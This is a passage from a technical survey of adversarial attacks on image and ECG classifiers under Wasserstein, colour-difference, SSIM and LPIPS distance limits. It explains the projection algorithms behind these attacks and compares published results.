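For $n$ pixels, $n^2$ unknowns shrink to $2n+1$. There is one $\alpha_i$ for each pixel that sends mass, one $\beta_j$ for each pixel that receives it, and a single number $\psi\ge 0$ that acts as a price on transport. At a high price, long moves become rare. The algorithm starts from arbitrary values and updates them in turn:

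$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{\beta_j-\psi C_{ij}-1}$$

$$\beta_j\leftarrow\lambda w_j-W\Big(\lambda e^{\lambda w_j}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i-\psi C_{ij}-1}\Big)$$

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+t\,\frac{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}-\epsilon}{\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}^2}$$

The first update rescales the rows of the plan so that each pixel sends out exactly the mass it holds. The second rescales the columns so that the mass arriving at each pixel matches the current estimate of the projected image. Its $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $s\,e^s$. The third raises the price if the plan costs more than $\epsilon$ and lowers it if the plan costs less, with a step size $t$ that the algorithm halves until the price stays non-negative. Once the values settle, the projected image is

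$$z_j=w_j-\beta_j/\lambda$$

Each round takes eight operations on tables with $n^2$ entries. The 5-by-5 local plans reduce the tables to 25 entries per pixel, so computation grows linearly with the number of pixels rather than quadratically. On CIFAR-10, a projection took 30 to 40 rounds for a batch of 100 images, with each round taking about 0.02 seconds. The attack allows up to 400 gradient steps, so a batch that needs all of them takes roughly five minutes. A faster method exists for the usual transport cost, which is the distance between pixels, but the general method also works for other transport costs.

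On CIFAR-10, the attack starts at a radius of 0.001 and repeatedly multiplies it by 1.17 until the model misclassifies the image or the radius reaches 0.53. A single run therefore gives accuracy at every radius in between. An ordinary ResNet-18 fell from 94.7% accuracy to 3% at radius 0.1, and a radius of 0.01 was enough to fool it on a quarter of the images. On MNIST, the attack needed far larger radii, succeeding on half the digits at radius 0.5 and on 94% at radius 1.

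### Why the approximation weakens the attack

Every image that projected Sinkhorn returns is within the Wasserstein budget, at least before clipping, but it isn't the nearest such image and can be far from it. Wu and colleagues tested this on two random 400-pixel images, 0.797 apart in Wasserstein distance, by projecting one onto a ball around the other.

| Radius | Where the projection should land | Where it landed, from most to least smoothing |
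|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.267, 0.402, 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.797 | 0.356, 0.498, 0.555 |

With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball, so a projection should not have changed it, but the algorithm moved it towards the centre. Less smoothing helped but increased the number of rounds, from 28 to 205 at radius 0.5. With even less smoothing, the computation failed numerically.

Part of the loss comes from how the algorithm counts transport costs. Suppose a row has three white pixels followed by three black ones, and each white pixel sends a tenth of its brightness to each neighbour. That makes five one-pixel moves of 0.1, at a total cost of 0.5. The moves between white pixels cancel out, so the only net change is that 0.1 moves from the last white pixel to the first black one, which could be done directly at a cost of 0.1. The entropy term encourages such exchanges between pixels,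 and they all count against the budget even when they cancel out.

Wu and colleagues give another explanation, using a uniformly grey image that needs no projection. The best plan would leave all the mass in place, but it has the worst entropy score of all the plans that produce this image. The squared-distance term is often too small to compensate. In the 400-pixel test, half the squared distance between the two images is about 0.0008, while spreading mass within a radius of 0.5 can lower the entropy term by roughly twice that at $\lambda=1{,}000$. The conflict gets worse as images grow, so larger images need a larger $\lambda$.

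When the projection in PGD pulls points towards the original image, it undoes small gradient steps. With small steps the attack hardly lowered accuracy, and it made progress only with steps so large that its path became erratic. On 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, it ended at an average distance of 0.11 from the originals, compared with 0.44 for an attack with exact projections.

### Projecting the plan exactly

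Wu and colleagues drop the image as a separate unknown and search over transport plans directly. A plan determines its image, because the brightness of pixel $j$ is the sum of column $j$. The attack therefore becomes

$$\max_{\Pi\ge 0}\ L\Big(\sum_i\Pi_{i\cdot},\,y\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta$$

where $L$ is the model's loss, $y$ the correct label, and $\delta$ the budget $\epsilon$ times the image's total brightness. The gradient is no harder to compute than before, since sending more mass to pixel $j$ affects the loss in the same way wherever the mass comes from.

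After a gradient step produces a table $G$, the attack needs the nearest transport plan that meets both constraints. The first constraint applies to each row separately, so only the limit on total transport cost links the rows. The algorithm enforces this limit with a single multiplier $\psi$. For a given $\psi$, it subtracts $\psi C_{ij}$ from every entry of $G$, then replaces each row with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that adds up to $x_i$, which mostly takes a sort. It then computes the plan's total transport cost. Bisection finds the right $\psi$ by raising it when the cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under, halving the range of candidates each time.

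Suppose a pixel of brightness 0.6 has one neighbour at distance 1, and the transport budget is 0.1. A gradient step gives the row (0.5, 0.5), meaning that 0.5 stays and 0.5 moves to the neighbour. This row sums to 1 instead of 0.6. The nearest row with the correct sum is (0.3, 0.3), but its transport cost of 0.3 exceeds the budget. Meeting the budget requires a penalty on transport cost, and the right penalty lies between 0 and 1.6. At the midpoint, 0.8, the penalty is so high that nothing moves. The next midpoint, 0.4, gives the row (0.5, 0.1), which sums to 0.6 and has a transport cost of exactly 0.1.

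Wu and colleagues call their method dual projection. In practice, its search range starts between 2 and 3 wide, and about 15 halvings narrow it to a width of 0.0001. Projected Sinkhorn averaged between 33 and 116 rounds in the same experiments. Each round of dual projection was also five to seven times faster than a round of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was about twice as fast on one graphics card and slightly slower on another.

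"Exact" here means the nearest plan, which does not always give the nearest image. This does not weaken the attack, because it searches over plans anyway. In the 400-pixel test, Wu and colleagues needed many rounds of gradient descent with the dual projection to find the nearest image and reach the correct distances of 0.500 and 0.797. More rounds would not have helped projected Sinkhorn, because it had already converged to the solution of a different problem.

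### Frank-Wolfe, which never projects

Their second attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which avoids projection. In each round, it treats the loss as linear, with the current gradient as its slope, and finds the best plan within the budget for that simpler problem. In round $t$, it moves a fraction $2/(t+1)$ of the way to that plan. A mixture of two plans within the budget is also within the budget, so the attack never exceeds it.

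The linear problem also reduces to finding one number, the multiplier $\psi$ on the transport constraint. Let $H_{ij}$ be minus the gradient of the loss at pixel $j$. For a given $\psi$, each pixel sends all its mass to the destination with the lowest $H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij}$, but destinations tie at exactly the value of $\psi$ the attack needs. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pixels and a budget of 0.5, where the first pixel has mass 1 and each unit it sends to the second improves the objective by 2. All the mass moves when $\psi$ is below 2, and none moves when it is above 2. At 2, every split gives the same minimum, although the correct solution sends half. A tiny rounding error can then move all the mass, which uses twice the budget.

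A little entropy smooths the jump. Each pixel now divides its mass among its destinations according to

$$\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{-(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{-(H_{ik}+\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}}$$

and bisection works as before. The smoothing constant $\gamma$ plays the role of $1/\lambda$ in projected Sinkhorn, but it does much less damage here. Wu and colleagues could keep it at 0.001 on all three datasets, and a small value doesn't slow the search for the price. Without the sort, each round is two to three times faster than in the dual projection.

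### Constrained Sinkhorn and a better gradient step

None of these methods stops a pixel from becoming brighter than white. Clipping afterwards can break a Wasserstein budget, so *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* builds the limit into the projection. The new condition is $z_j\le r$, where $r$ is the share of the total brightness that one fully white pixel holds. It brings in one more variable per pixel:

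$$\phi_j=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(w_j-r)-\beta_j\big),\qquad z_j=w_j-(\beta_j+\phi_j)/\lambda$$

If a pixel would end up below white, $\phi_j$ is zero and nothing changes, but if the pixel would exceed white, $\phi_j$ is just large enough to bring it back to $r$. The algorithm stops only when the plan's cost exceeds the budget by no more than 1% and the total mass is within 0.01 of its correct value.

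The extra condition increased the time to attack the whole MNIST test set from 34 minutes to 78. Starting each projection from the variables of the previous one reduced it to 38 minutes.

The bigger gain came from the gradient step. The 2019 attack used only the sign of each gradient entry, as L_infinity attacks do, so each step changed every pixel by the same amount before projection. This probably works poorly when total brightness must stay fixed, because the projection has to undo much of the change. The new attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which is the steepest direction under L_2. It also takes much larger steps, which can change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass.

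On an ordinary MNIST model, the original attack needed an average radius of 0.443 to cause an error. The constrained projection alone raised this slightly, to 0.460, as expected from a stricter rule. With the new step, it fell to 0.135. This attack still used the entropy-smoothed projection, so much of the original attack's weakness on MNIST must have come from its steps.

### Accuracy of undefended models

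Wu and colleagues attacked the same ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as the 2019 work, as well as a ResNet-50 on the first 100 images of the ImageNet validation set. They describe their ImageNet examples as the first Wasserstein adversarial examples on that dataset. The table shows the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly under attack. For projected Sinkhorn, it shows the best result among the settings that ran without numerical failure.

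| Dataset (accuracy without attack) | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Frank-Wolfe | Dual projection | Dual projection, pixel limit ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (98.9%) | 0.1 | 95.2 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 58.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 40.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (94.8%) | 0.001 | 89.9 | 33.5 | 30.3 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 65.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
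| ImageNet (72%) | 0.001 | 61.2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.005 | 38.1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, the dual projection reduced accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, while the 2019 attack needed a radius of 0.1 to reach about the same level. The earlier figures therefore overstated the model's robustness about twentyfold. Tuning explains only a little of the gap, since projected Sinkhorn left accuracy at 85.7% with the 2019 setting and still at 65.6% with the weakest smoothing that ran.

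The ImageNet sample has only 100 images. With 7 correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, though the large drop from 72% is beyond doubt. The Sinkhorn figures for ImageNet call for more caution, because several, such as 61.2%, are impossible for a sample of exactly 100 images and must come from a different sample.

The last column shows how much the attack gains from pixels brighter than the valid maximum. On MNIST at a radius of 0.5, the unrestricted attack made some pixels more than four times as bright as white, and in the worst image nearly 16% of the mass was above that maximum. Digits are especially prone to this because their strokes are already white. Wu and colleagues correct the finished transport plan with another algorithm that caps what each pixel may receive, and their main results include this correction. They had no efficient way to apply it to projected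 Sinkhorn, so the comparison in the table is biased in that attack's favor.

Correcting a transport plan only at the end can make an attack weaker than searching among valid images from the start. On one adversarially trained MNIST model, accuracy under the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. A larger radius can't make the best attack weaker, so the correction must have spoiled attacks that had worked. The 7% to 9% accuracy remaining on ImageNet may likewise reflect the correction more than the model's robustness, since accuracy was zero without the correction.

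Constrained Sinkhorn respects the limit throughout, but neither of the 2020 papers compares its attack with the other's. Interpolating between the accuracies that Wu and colleagues report on MNIST allows a rough comparison. It gives an average breaking radius of about 0.13 for the dual projection, close to the 0.135 of the constrained attack. The models may differ, so this suggests only that the two attacks are similarly strong.

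A given radius also lets an attack alter many more pixels at higher resolution, although they make up the same fraction of the image. On a uniform grey image, a radius of 0.001 is enough to move all of one pixel's intensity into a neighbouring pixel at CIFAR-10 size, and to do the same for 50 pixels at ImageNet size.

### Outlines or scattered dots

Wu and colleagues think the 2019 perturbations trace the shapes in the image because of heavy smoothing, not because of the distance itself. Smoothing makes every pixel share its mass with its neighbours, and these exchanges cancel wherever brightness is even, as in the row of white and black pixels above. More mass flows one way than the other only at an edge, so the perturbation appears along the edges.

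In their own Frank-Wolfe attack, the outlines were missing at $\gamma=0.001$ and appeared at $\gamma=10$. The 2019 experiments support the same conclusion. With $\lambda$ at 1 or 10, the projection blurred digits so badly that the attack found no adversarial examples.

One setting switches the outlines on and off, which is good evidence for Wu and colleagues' account. To show the effect of smoothing, they ran projected Sinkhorn with smaller steps than in their accuracy tests, so their pictures exaggerate the contrast a little. With the larger steps, projected Sinkhorn's perturbations were often just blurry, though still much denser than those of the exact methods.

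Another attack provides some evidence that the choice of distance also affects how the changes look. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) alters features in the inner layers of a decoder, a network that generates images from a compact code, and minimises the size of the resulting change instead of fixing a budget. On MNIST, minimising Wasserstein distance left fewer grey smudges around the digits than minimising L_2. But both versions tended to concentrate their changes around edges, and the decoder limits the images both can produce, so this result doesn't establish what changes from an unrestricted Wasserstein attack would look like.

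### Cheaper attacks and time series

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) present another attack based on PGD in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* and describe it as needing much less computation than existing attacks.

For data along a single line, such as a sensor reading over time, the distance itself is easy to compute. As with the row of six pixels, it is the sum of the mass crossing each boundary, which for two series $u$ and $v$ of length $n$ is

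$$d_W(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i}u_j-\sum_{j=1}^{i}v_j\Big|$$

The formula requires no transport plan and has a usable gradient. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) uses it to attack classifiers of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The attack projects a series by gradient descent on the distance, stopping as soon as the series is within budget. Like projected Sinkhorn, this gives an allowed point but not necessarily the nearest one.

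Descending from far outside the budget was slow and often ended at a poor solution, so the attack first clips the series to an L_infinity limit and starts the descent from there. This two-step version generally fooled the models more often. In an example with both perturbations at a distance of 0.99, the clipped one was also harder to see. But clipping puts the attack under two budgets at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the Wasserstein limit.

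The formula measures transport only if both series have the same total. Otherwise, it counts the surplus at every step from where it occurs to the end of the series. In a series of 96 steps, an extra bump at the first step adds 96 times as much to the distance as the same bump at the last. The projection algorithm, as Wang and colleagues published it, includes nothing to keep the totals equal.

The highest success rates were 100% on ECG5000, which has five classes, and 62% on ECG200 and 74% on ECGFiveDays, which have two each. Wang and colleagues suggest that ECG5000 was easier because its classes overlap and any of four wrong labels counts as a success. On the two-class datasets, success rose with either budget at first and then fell. Since a larger budget includes every perturbation a smaller one allows, the fall means the search missed adversarial examples that exist, and the networks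 may be more vulnerable than the measured rates show.

Wang and colleagues also report that their attack usually succeeds more often than L_infinity PGD at the same scale. To match the scales, they set PGD's budget to the largest L_infinity change among their own adversarial examples. All of their examples were therefore within PGD's budget, so a perfect L_infinity attack would have done at least as well. The comparison shows that PGD failed to find attacks within its budget, not that the Wasserstein budget allows better ones. Their claim that the altered ECGs look more natural rests on their own inspection of a few plots rather than on a test with cardiologists or anyone else.

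## Image attacks limited by colour difference and learned similarity

A Wasserstein budget accounts for how far brightness moves, but not for how visible the change is. Another group of attacks uses distances that researchers built or tested with human viewers. Some compare colours pixel by pixel, others compare contrast and structure, and the most influential one, LPIPS, compares the features a neural network computes from the two images.

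### The CIEDE2000 colour difference

Equal steps in red, green and blue (RGB) values don't look equally large. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) shows this with a patch of vivid green. Random noise of up to 15 levels is plainly visible in the green channel but not in the blue, although every L_p norm gives the two changes the same size.

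CIEDE2000 is a standard formula for how different two colours look, published by the International Commission on Illumination. It describes each colour by lightness $L$, chroma $C$ (how vivid the colour is) and hue $H$, and combines the differences:

$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\Big)^2+R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

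The weights $S_L$, $S_C$, $S_H$ and $R_T$ come from large studies of human colour vision and depend on the colours being compared. For example, $S_C$ grows with chroma, so the same change in chroma counts for less in a vivid colour than in a dull one.

For a whole image, Zhao and colleagues square the colour differences at all the pixels, add them up and take the square root. This measure still compares images pixel by pixel, so shifting an image sideways produces a large distance here too.

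### Two attacks that minimise colour difference

PerC-C&W takes Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack and replaces the L_2 term with the colour distance:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|\Delta E_{00}(x,x')\|_2+\lambda f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the attack's loss and $\lambda$ is the trade-off weight. Searching for $\lambda$ is slow because its best value varies a lot between images.

PerC-AL avoids the search by alternating between two goals. Until the image fools the model, the attack steps in the direction that moves the model's output closer to the wrong answer. Once the image fools the model, the attack steps in the direction that most reduces the colour distance, until the image no longer does. The image crosses the model's decision boundary repeatedly, and the attack keeps the successful version with the smallest colour distance. After each step, it rounds the pixel values to levels that an ordinary image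 file can store.

Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, each with a preset wrong label as the target. For comparison, they ran Carlini and Wagner's L_2 attack, a faster L_2 attack called DDN, and I-FGSM, an L_infinity attack much like PGD. All five attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average size of the changes at the largest computing budget. The L_2 column appears to use pixel values from 0 to 1.

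| Attack | L_2 | L_infinity (levels out of 255) | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 2.51 | 1.59 | 317.96 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

PerC-AL's colour distance is roughly half of DDN's, but its L_2 norm is 38% larger and its largest single change is more than twice as big. PerC-AL also needs much less computation than PerC-C&W. It reached a colour distance of 69.49 in 100 steps, while PerC-C&W took 9,000 steps to reach about the same distance.

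The colour attacks were bound to do well in the last column because they minimise the quantity it reports. Those scores don't show that people notice the changes less, and Zhao and colleagues support that claim with example pictures rather than a test with viewers. They see the clearest benefit in smooth areas of strong colour, but concede that neither their attacks nor the usual ones hide changes well in smooth areas of weak colour, such as a grey wall.

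They also expect colour distance to matter more when an attack has to be strong. In a second experiment, a wrong class had to outscore the correct one by 40, rather than by any amount. The average colour distance was then 115.17 for PerC-AL and 136.22 for PerC-C&W, compared with 241.92 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 238.37 for DDN. DDN also failed on 1.9% of the images, while the other three attacks succeeded on all of them.

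Such high-confidence examples are more likely to survive processing. Zhao and colleagues tried JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction (storing fewer brightness levels), two simple defences that can remove small changes. PerC-C&W's images withstood both better than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack in every setting, and PerC-AL's withstood them better than DDN's. I-FGSM's images were the most robust and had by far the largest colour distance. This ordering suggests that images survive better with larger changes in RGB values, which an attacker can hide by using a colour distance.

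PerC-AL's advantage on other models was small. With the margin at 40, 7.2% of its images also fooled the network VGG-16, compared with 5.7% of DDN's, a difference of about 11 images out of 767.

A variant of PerC-AL accounts for texture by multiplying each pixel's colour difference by $1-\sigma$, where $\sigma$ reflects how much the values vary in the surrounding 3-by-3 block. Changes to rough texture then add less to the measured difference, and in the published example the perturbation moves out of the smooth areas.

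### Structural similarity

The SSIM score used in several earlier experiments also makes changes cheaper where an image already varies. In the simplified form used by Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, the similarity of two greyscale images $a$ and $b$ is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{k_1+2m_am_b}{k_1+m_a^2+m_b^2}\times\frac{k_2+2s_{ab}}{k_2+s_a^2+s_b^2}$$

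where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the mean pixel values, $s_a$ and $s_b$ the standard deviations and $s_{ab}$ the covariance. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1, keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical images score 1.

Three changes with the same L_2 size can have very different scores. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 in an image with a mean of 0.5 affects only the first factor and gives a score of 0.98. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects the second factor and gives 0.89 if the image's own standard deviation is 0.2, but 0.37 if the image is nearly smooth, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

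SSIM is hard to optimise directly, so Hameed and György set a separate minimum for each of its two factors. Their attack adjusts the image by gradient descent while raising the penalty for any factor that falls below its minimum.

One of their examples is good evidence for preferring SSIM to L_p norms. They altered a handwritten 3 with their own attack and with the elastic net attack, which minimises a mixture of L_1 and squared L_2. The changes were almost identical in size, with L_1 norms of 10.88 and 10.95 and L_2 norms of 2.67 and 2.69. But the SSIM scores were 0.58 and 0.39, and only the digit altered by their own attack was still easy to read.

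The first digit also had an L_infinity change of 0.99, so at least one pixel went almost from black to white or the reverse. The digit is still recognisable, but the tampering is obvious. On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György found that an SSIM score of about 0.7 kept the class recognisable, but they could still see changes at scores of 0.95 and above. At the levels they used, an SSIM limit is better at keeping images recognisable than at hiding the changes.

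Image quality depends on the attack used as well as the limit. In *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework* (2021), all the attacks succeeded less often as image quality rose, but at a 90% success rate one of them kept SSIM above 0.90 while the others were below 0.75.

### LPIPS

SSIM also penalises small rotations, as Sharif and colleagues showed with an image of a horse. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares images using a neural network's internal features instead of means and variances. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS and a dataset of human similarity judgements, and found that such features matched those judgements far better than earlier metrics did. This held for several network designs, and even for networks trained without labels.

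Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, define the distance as follows. Pass an image $x$ through a convolutional network $g$ with $L$ layers. The output of layer $l$ is a grid of $w_l$ by $h_l$ positions, with a list of channel values at each position. Divide each list by its Euclidean length, so that it has length 1, and write $\hat g_l(x)$ for the result. Then divide each layer by the square root of its number of positions and join all the layers into one long vector:

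$$\phi(x)=\Big(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\ \ldots,\ \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\Big)$$

The LPIPS distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their vectors:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Suppose a layer has two channels, with values 3 and 4 at some position. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If a change to the image doubles both values, the normalised vector stays the same and that position adds nothing to the distance. If the change swaps the two values, the normalised vector becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away from the original. On a grid of 10 by 10 positions, a swap at one position contributes 0.028 to the distance, and a swap at every position contributes 0.28. The division by layer size therefore stops layers with large grids from dominating.

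*Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) reproduces the formula for the original LPIPS, which multiplies each channel by a weight learned from human judgements and adds up squared differences without taking a square root. Laidlaw and colleagues take the square root and leave out the weights, so they don't need a dataset of judgements. If all the weights were 1, a distance of 0.5 in their version would be 0.25 in the original, so LPIPS values from different papers are often not comparable.

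### The neural perceptual threat model

Ideally, a threat model would allow every change that people can't perceive. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as $d^*(x,\tilde x)\le\epsilon^*$, where $d^*$ is the true perceptual distance and $\epsilon^*$ the point at which people begin to notice. Nobody can compute $d^*$, so they put LPIPS in its place. Their neural perceptual threat model allows any image $\tilde x$ within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, and an attack on a classifier $f$ succeeds if

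$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2\le\epsilon$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Everything depends on how well LPIPS stands in for the eye. It correlated well with what viewers noticed in their own study, but attackers can fool it too, as *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) demonstrates.

The network that supplies $\phi$ can be the classifier under attack, which makes the attack self-bounded, or a separate network, which makes it externally bounded. In a self-bounded attack, the same $\epsilon$ allows different images for different classifiers. Distances measured with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, tend to be about twice those measured with ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance with AlexNet in nearly all their evaluations so that every classifier has the same limit.

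### Perceptual PGD

Both of their attacks try to maximise a loss $\mathcal L$, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The model errs when this loss is positive. Like standard PGD, Perceptual PGD (PPGD) takes a step and then projects, but both operations are harder than under an L_p norm.

Under L_infinity, the best small step is the sign of the gradient. Under LPIPS, it depends on how the activations respond to each pixel. PPGD treats both the loss and the activations as linear near the current image. With $J$ for the Jacobian, the table of how much each activation changes per unit change in each pixel value, the problem is to find the step $\delta$ that solves

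$$\max_\delta\ (\nabla\mathcal L)^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size in LPIPS distance. The solution is

$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L}{\|(J^+)^\top\nabla\mathcal L\|_2}$$

with $J^+$ the pseudoinverse of $J$. The denominator only sets the length. The inverse in the numerator favours pixel changes that the activations barely register. Suppose two pixels affect the loss equally, but the second moves the activations ten times as much as the first, and the two effects don't overlap. Then $J^\top J$ has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, and the step changes the first pixel 100 times as much as the second.

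For an ImageNet photograph, $J^\top J$ has as many entries as an unrestricted transport plan, so PPGD never builds it. It solves the linear system $J^\top J\,\delta=\nabla\mathcal L$ by conjugate gradients, which needs only the product of the matrix with one vector at a time. To multiply a vector $v$ by $J$, the attack shifts the image slightly along $v$ and measures how the activations change. Backpropagation then multiplies the result by $J^\top$. Five rounds give an approximate direction, which the attack scales to the required length.

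If the new image is outside the bound, PPGD has to project it, and again an exact answer is out of reach because the set of allowed images is not convex. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations. Bisection moves the image straight back towards the original and halves the range ten times to find where the line crosses the bound. Newton's method instead follows the gradient of the distance. With $r=d(\tilde x,x)-\epsilon$ for the excess, it repeats

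$$\tilde x\leftarrow\tilde x-\frac{(r+s)\,\nabla r}{\|\nabla r\|_2^2}$$

until $r$ is no longer positive, which usually takes two or three rounds. The small constant $s=0.01$ makes each round aim slightly inside the bound.

### The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), belongs to the penalty family:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\ \mathcal L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2-\epsilon\big)$$

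Carlini and Wagner's penalty grows with every change, however small, whereas this one is zero until the image reaches the bound and then rises in proportion to the excess. The attack can therefore change the image up to the bound without penalty.

LPA runs five series of gradient steps, starting with $\lambda=0.01$. If the image is outside the bound at the end of a series, the attack multiplies $\lambda$ by ten before the next one. If the image is still outside after the fifth series, the attack projects it back within the bound.

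The step length, measured in LPIPS distance rather than pixel values, shrinks from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/10$ over each series. To convert this length to pixel values, LPA moves the image a short way along the gradient, measures how much the LPIPS distance changes, and assumes it keeps changing at the same rate. This takes one extra evaluation of the distance per step, whereas PPGD has to solve a linear system.

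### How the two attacks compare

Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPGD and LPA on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against classifiers they had trained to resist perceptual attacks. When they measured distance with AlexNet and bounded it at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, PPGD succeeded on 47.9%, 68.6% and 91.8% of images, and LPA on 76.5%, 98.4% and 100%.

At each bound, viewers noticed LPA's changes more often than PPGD's, which accounts for part of LPA's lead. When the bounds were set so that viewers noticed the two about equally often (1 for PPGD and 0.5 for LPA), the lead was much smaller, with success rates of 98.4% for LPA and 91.8% for PPGD.

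The choice of network for measuring distance matters even more than the choice of attack. In another comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one perceptually trained ResNet-50 in eight ways. They set the bound at 0.25 for self-bounded attacks and 0.5 for AlexNet-bounded attacks, because AlexNet gives larger distances. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Network that measures the distance | Projection | PPGD | LPA |
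|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Bisection | 43.3 | 39.6 |
| The classifier itself | Newton | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| AlexNet | Bisection | 45.2 | 4.2 |
| AlexNet | Newton | 28.7 | 2.4 |

When perceptual distance is measured with AlexNet, LPA reduces the classifier's accuracy to almost zero. When it is measured with the classifier's own activations, the two methods are about equally strong, and both are much weaker than LPA with AlexNet. One likely reason is that a self-bounded attack must change the classifier's activations to change its answer, and those changes use up the attack's budget. With an external network, the attacker can exploit image changes that affect the classifier but not AlexNet. The classifier's training may also have played a part, because its 2.4% accuracy matches the result reported elsewhere in the paper for a model trained against self-bounded attacks.

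LPA uses the projection only once, at the end, for images still over the bound. Switching the projection from bisection to Newton's method nevertheless raised accuracy under the self-bounded version by 14 points, so many images must have been outside the bound after all five series. The penalty alone therefore often fails to keep the attack within the bound.

Neither attack clearly needs less computation. By the published formulas, PPGD takes 800 forward passes (runs of an image through a network) and LPA takes 612, assuming 40 steps per series, AlexNet to measure perceptual distance, and bisection for the projection. Projecting with Newton's method, which is faster, reduces PPGD to about 500. An ordinary PGD attack with the 200 steps that Laidlaw and colleagues use for testing takes 200. Both attacks are therefore practical for testing, but training against them requires a version that needs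 less computation.

### Warping, recolouring and combined attacks

Two other attacks restrict how an image can be altered, rather than how far the result can be from the original. StAdv, from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), assigns each pixel of the new image a small displacement and gives it the colour at the displaced point in the original, blending neighbouring pixels if that point falls between pixels. Instead of an L_p limit, it uses a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels' displacements, so that shapes bend smoothly.

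*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, which passes every pixel's colour through a single function, so pixels that had the same colour still match afterwards. The function can shift each colour only by a limited amount, and a penalty makes similar colours shift alike. This is preferably done in CIELUV, a colour space where colours the same distance apart look about equally different.

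LPIPS gives a common scale for such different changes. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) used it in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* to study attacks that combine several kinds of change. The attacks apply one change after another, for example noise and then a warp, and optimise the settings of all the changes together.

Noise and warping suit different parts of a picture. At a border between black and white, shifting the sampling point by 0.4 pixels can change a pixel by 40% of the full range, or about 102 levels. The same shift changes nothing on a plain background, while noise can change any pixel by up to eight levels. Jordan and colleagues prove that, for an image with both flat and high-contrast areas, combining noise and warping can produce pictures that neither can produce alone within the same limits.

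They then attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained on the combination. The table shows four of their settings.

| Noise limit (levels out of 255) | Warp limit (pixels) | Accuracy under attack | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

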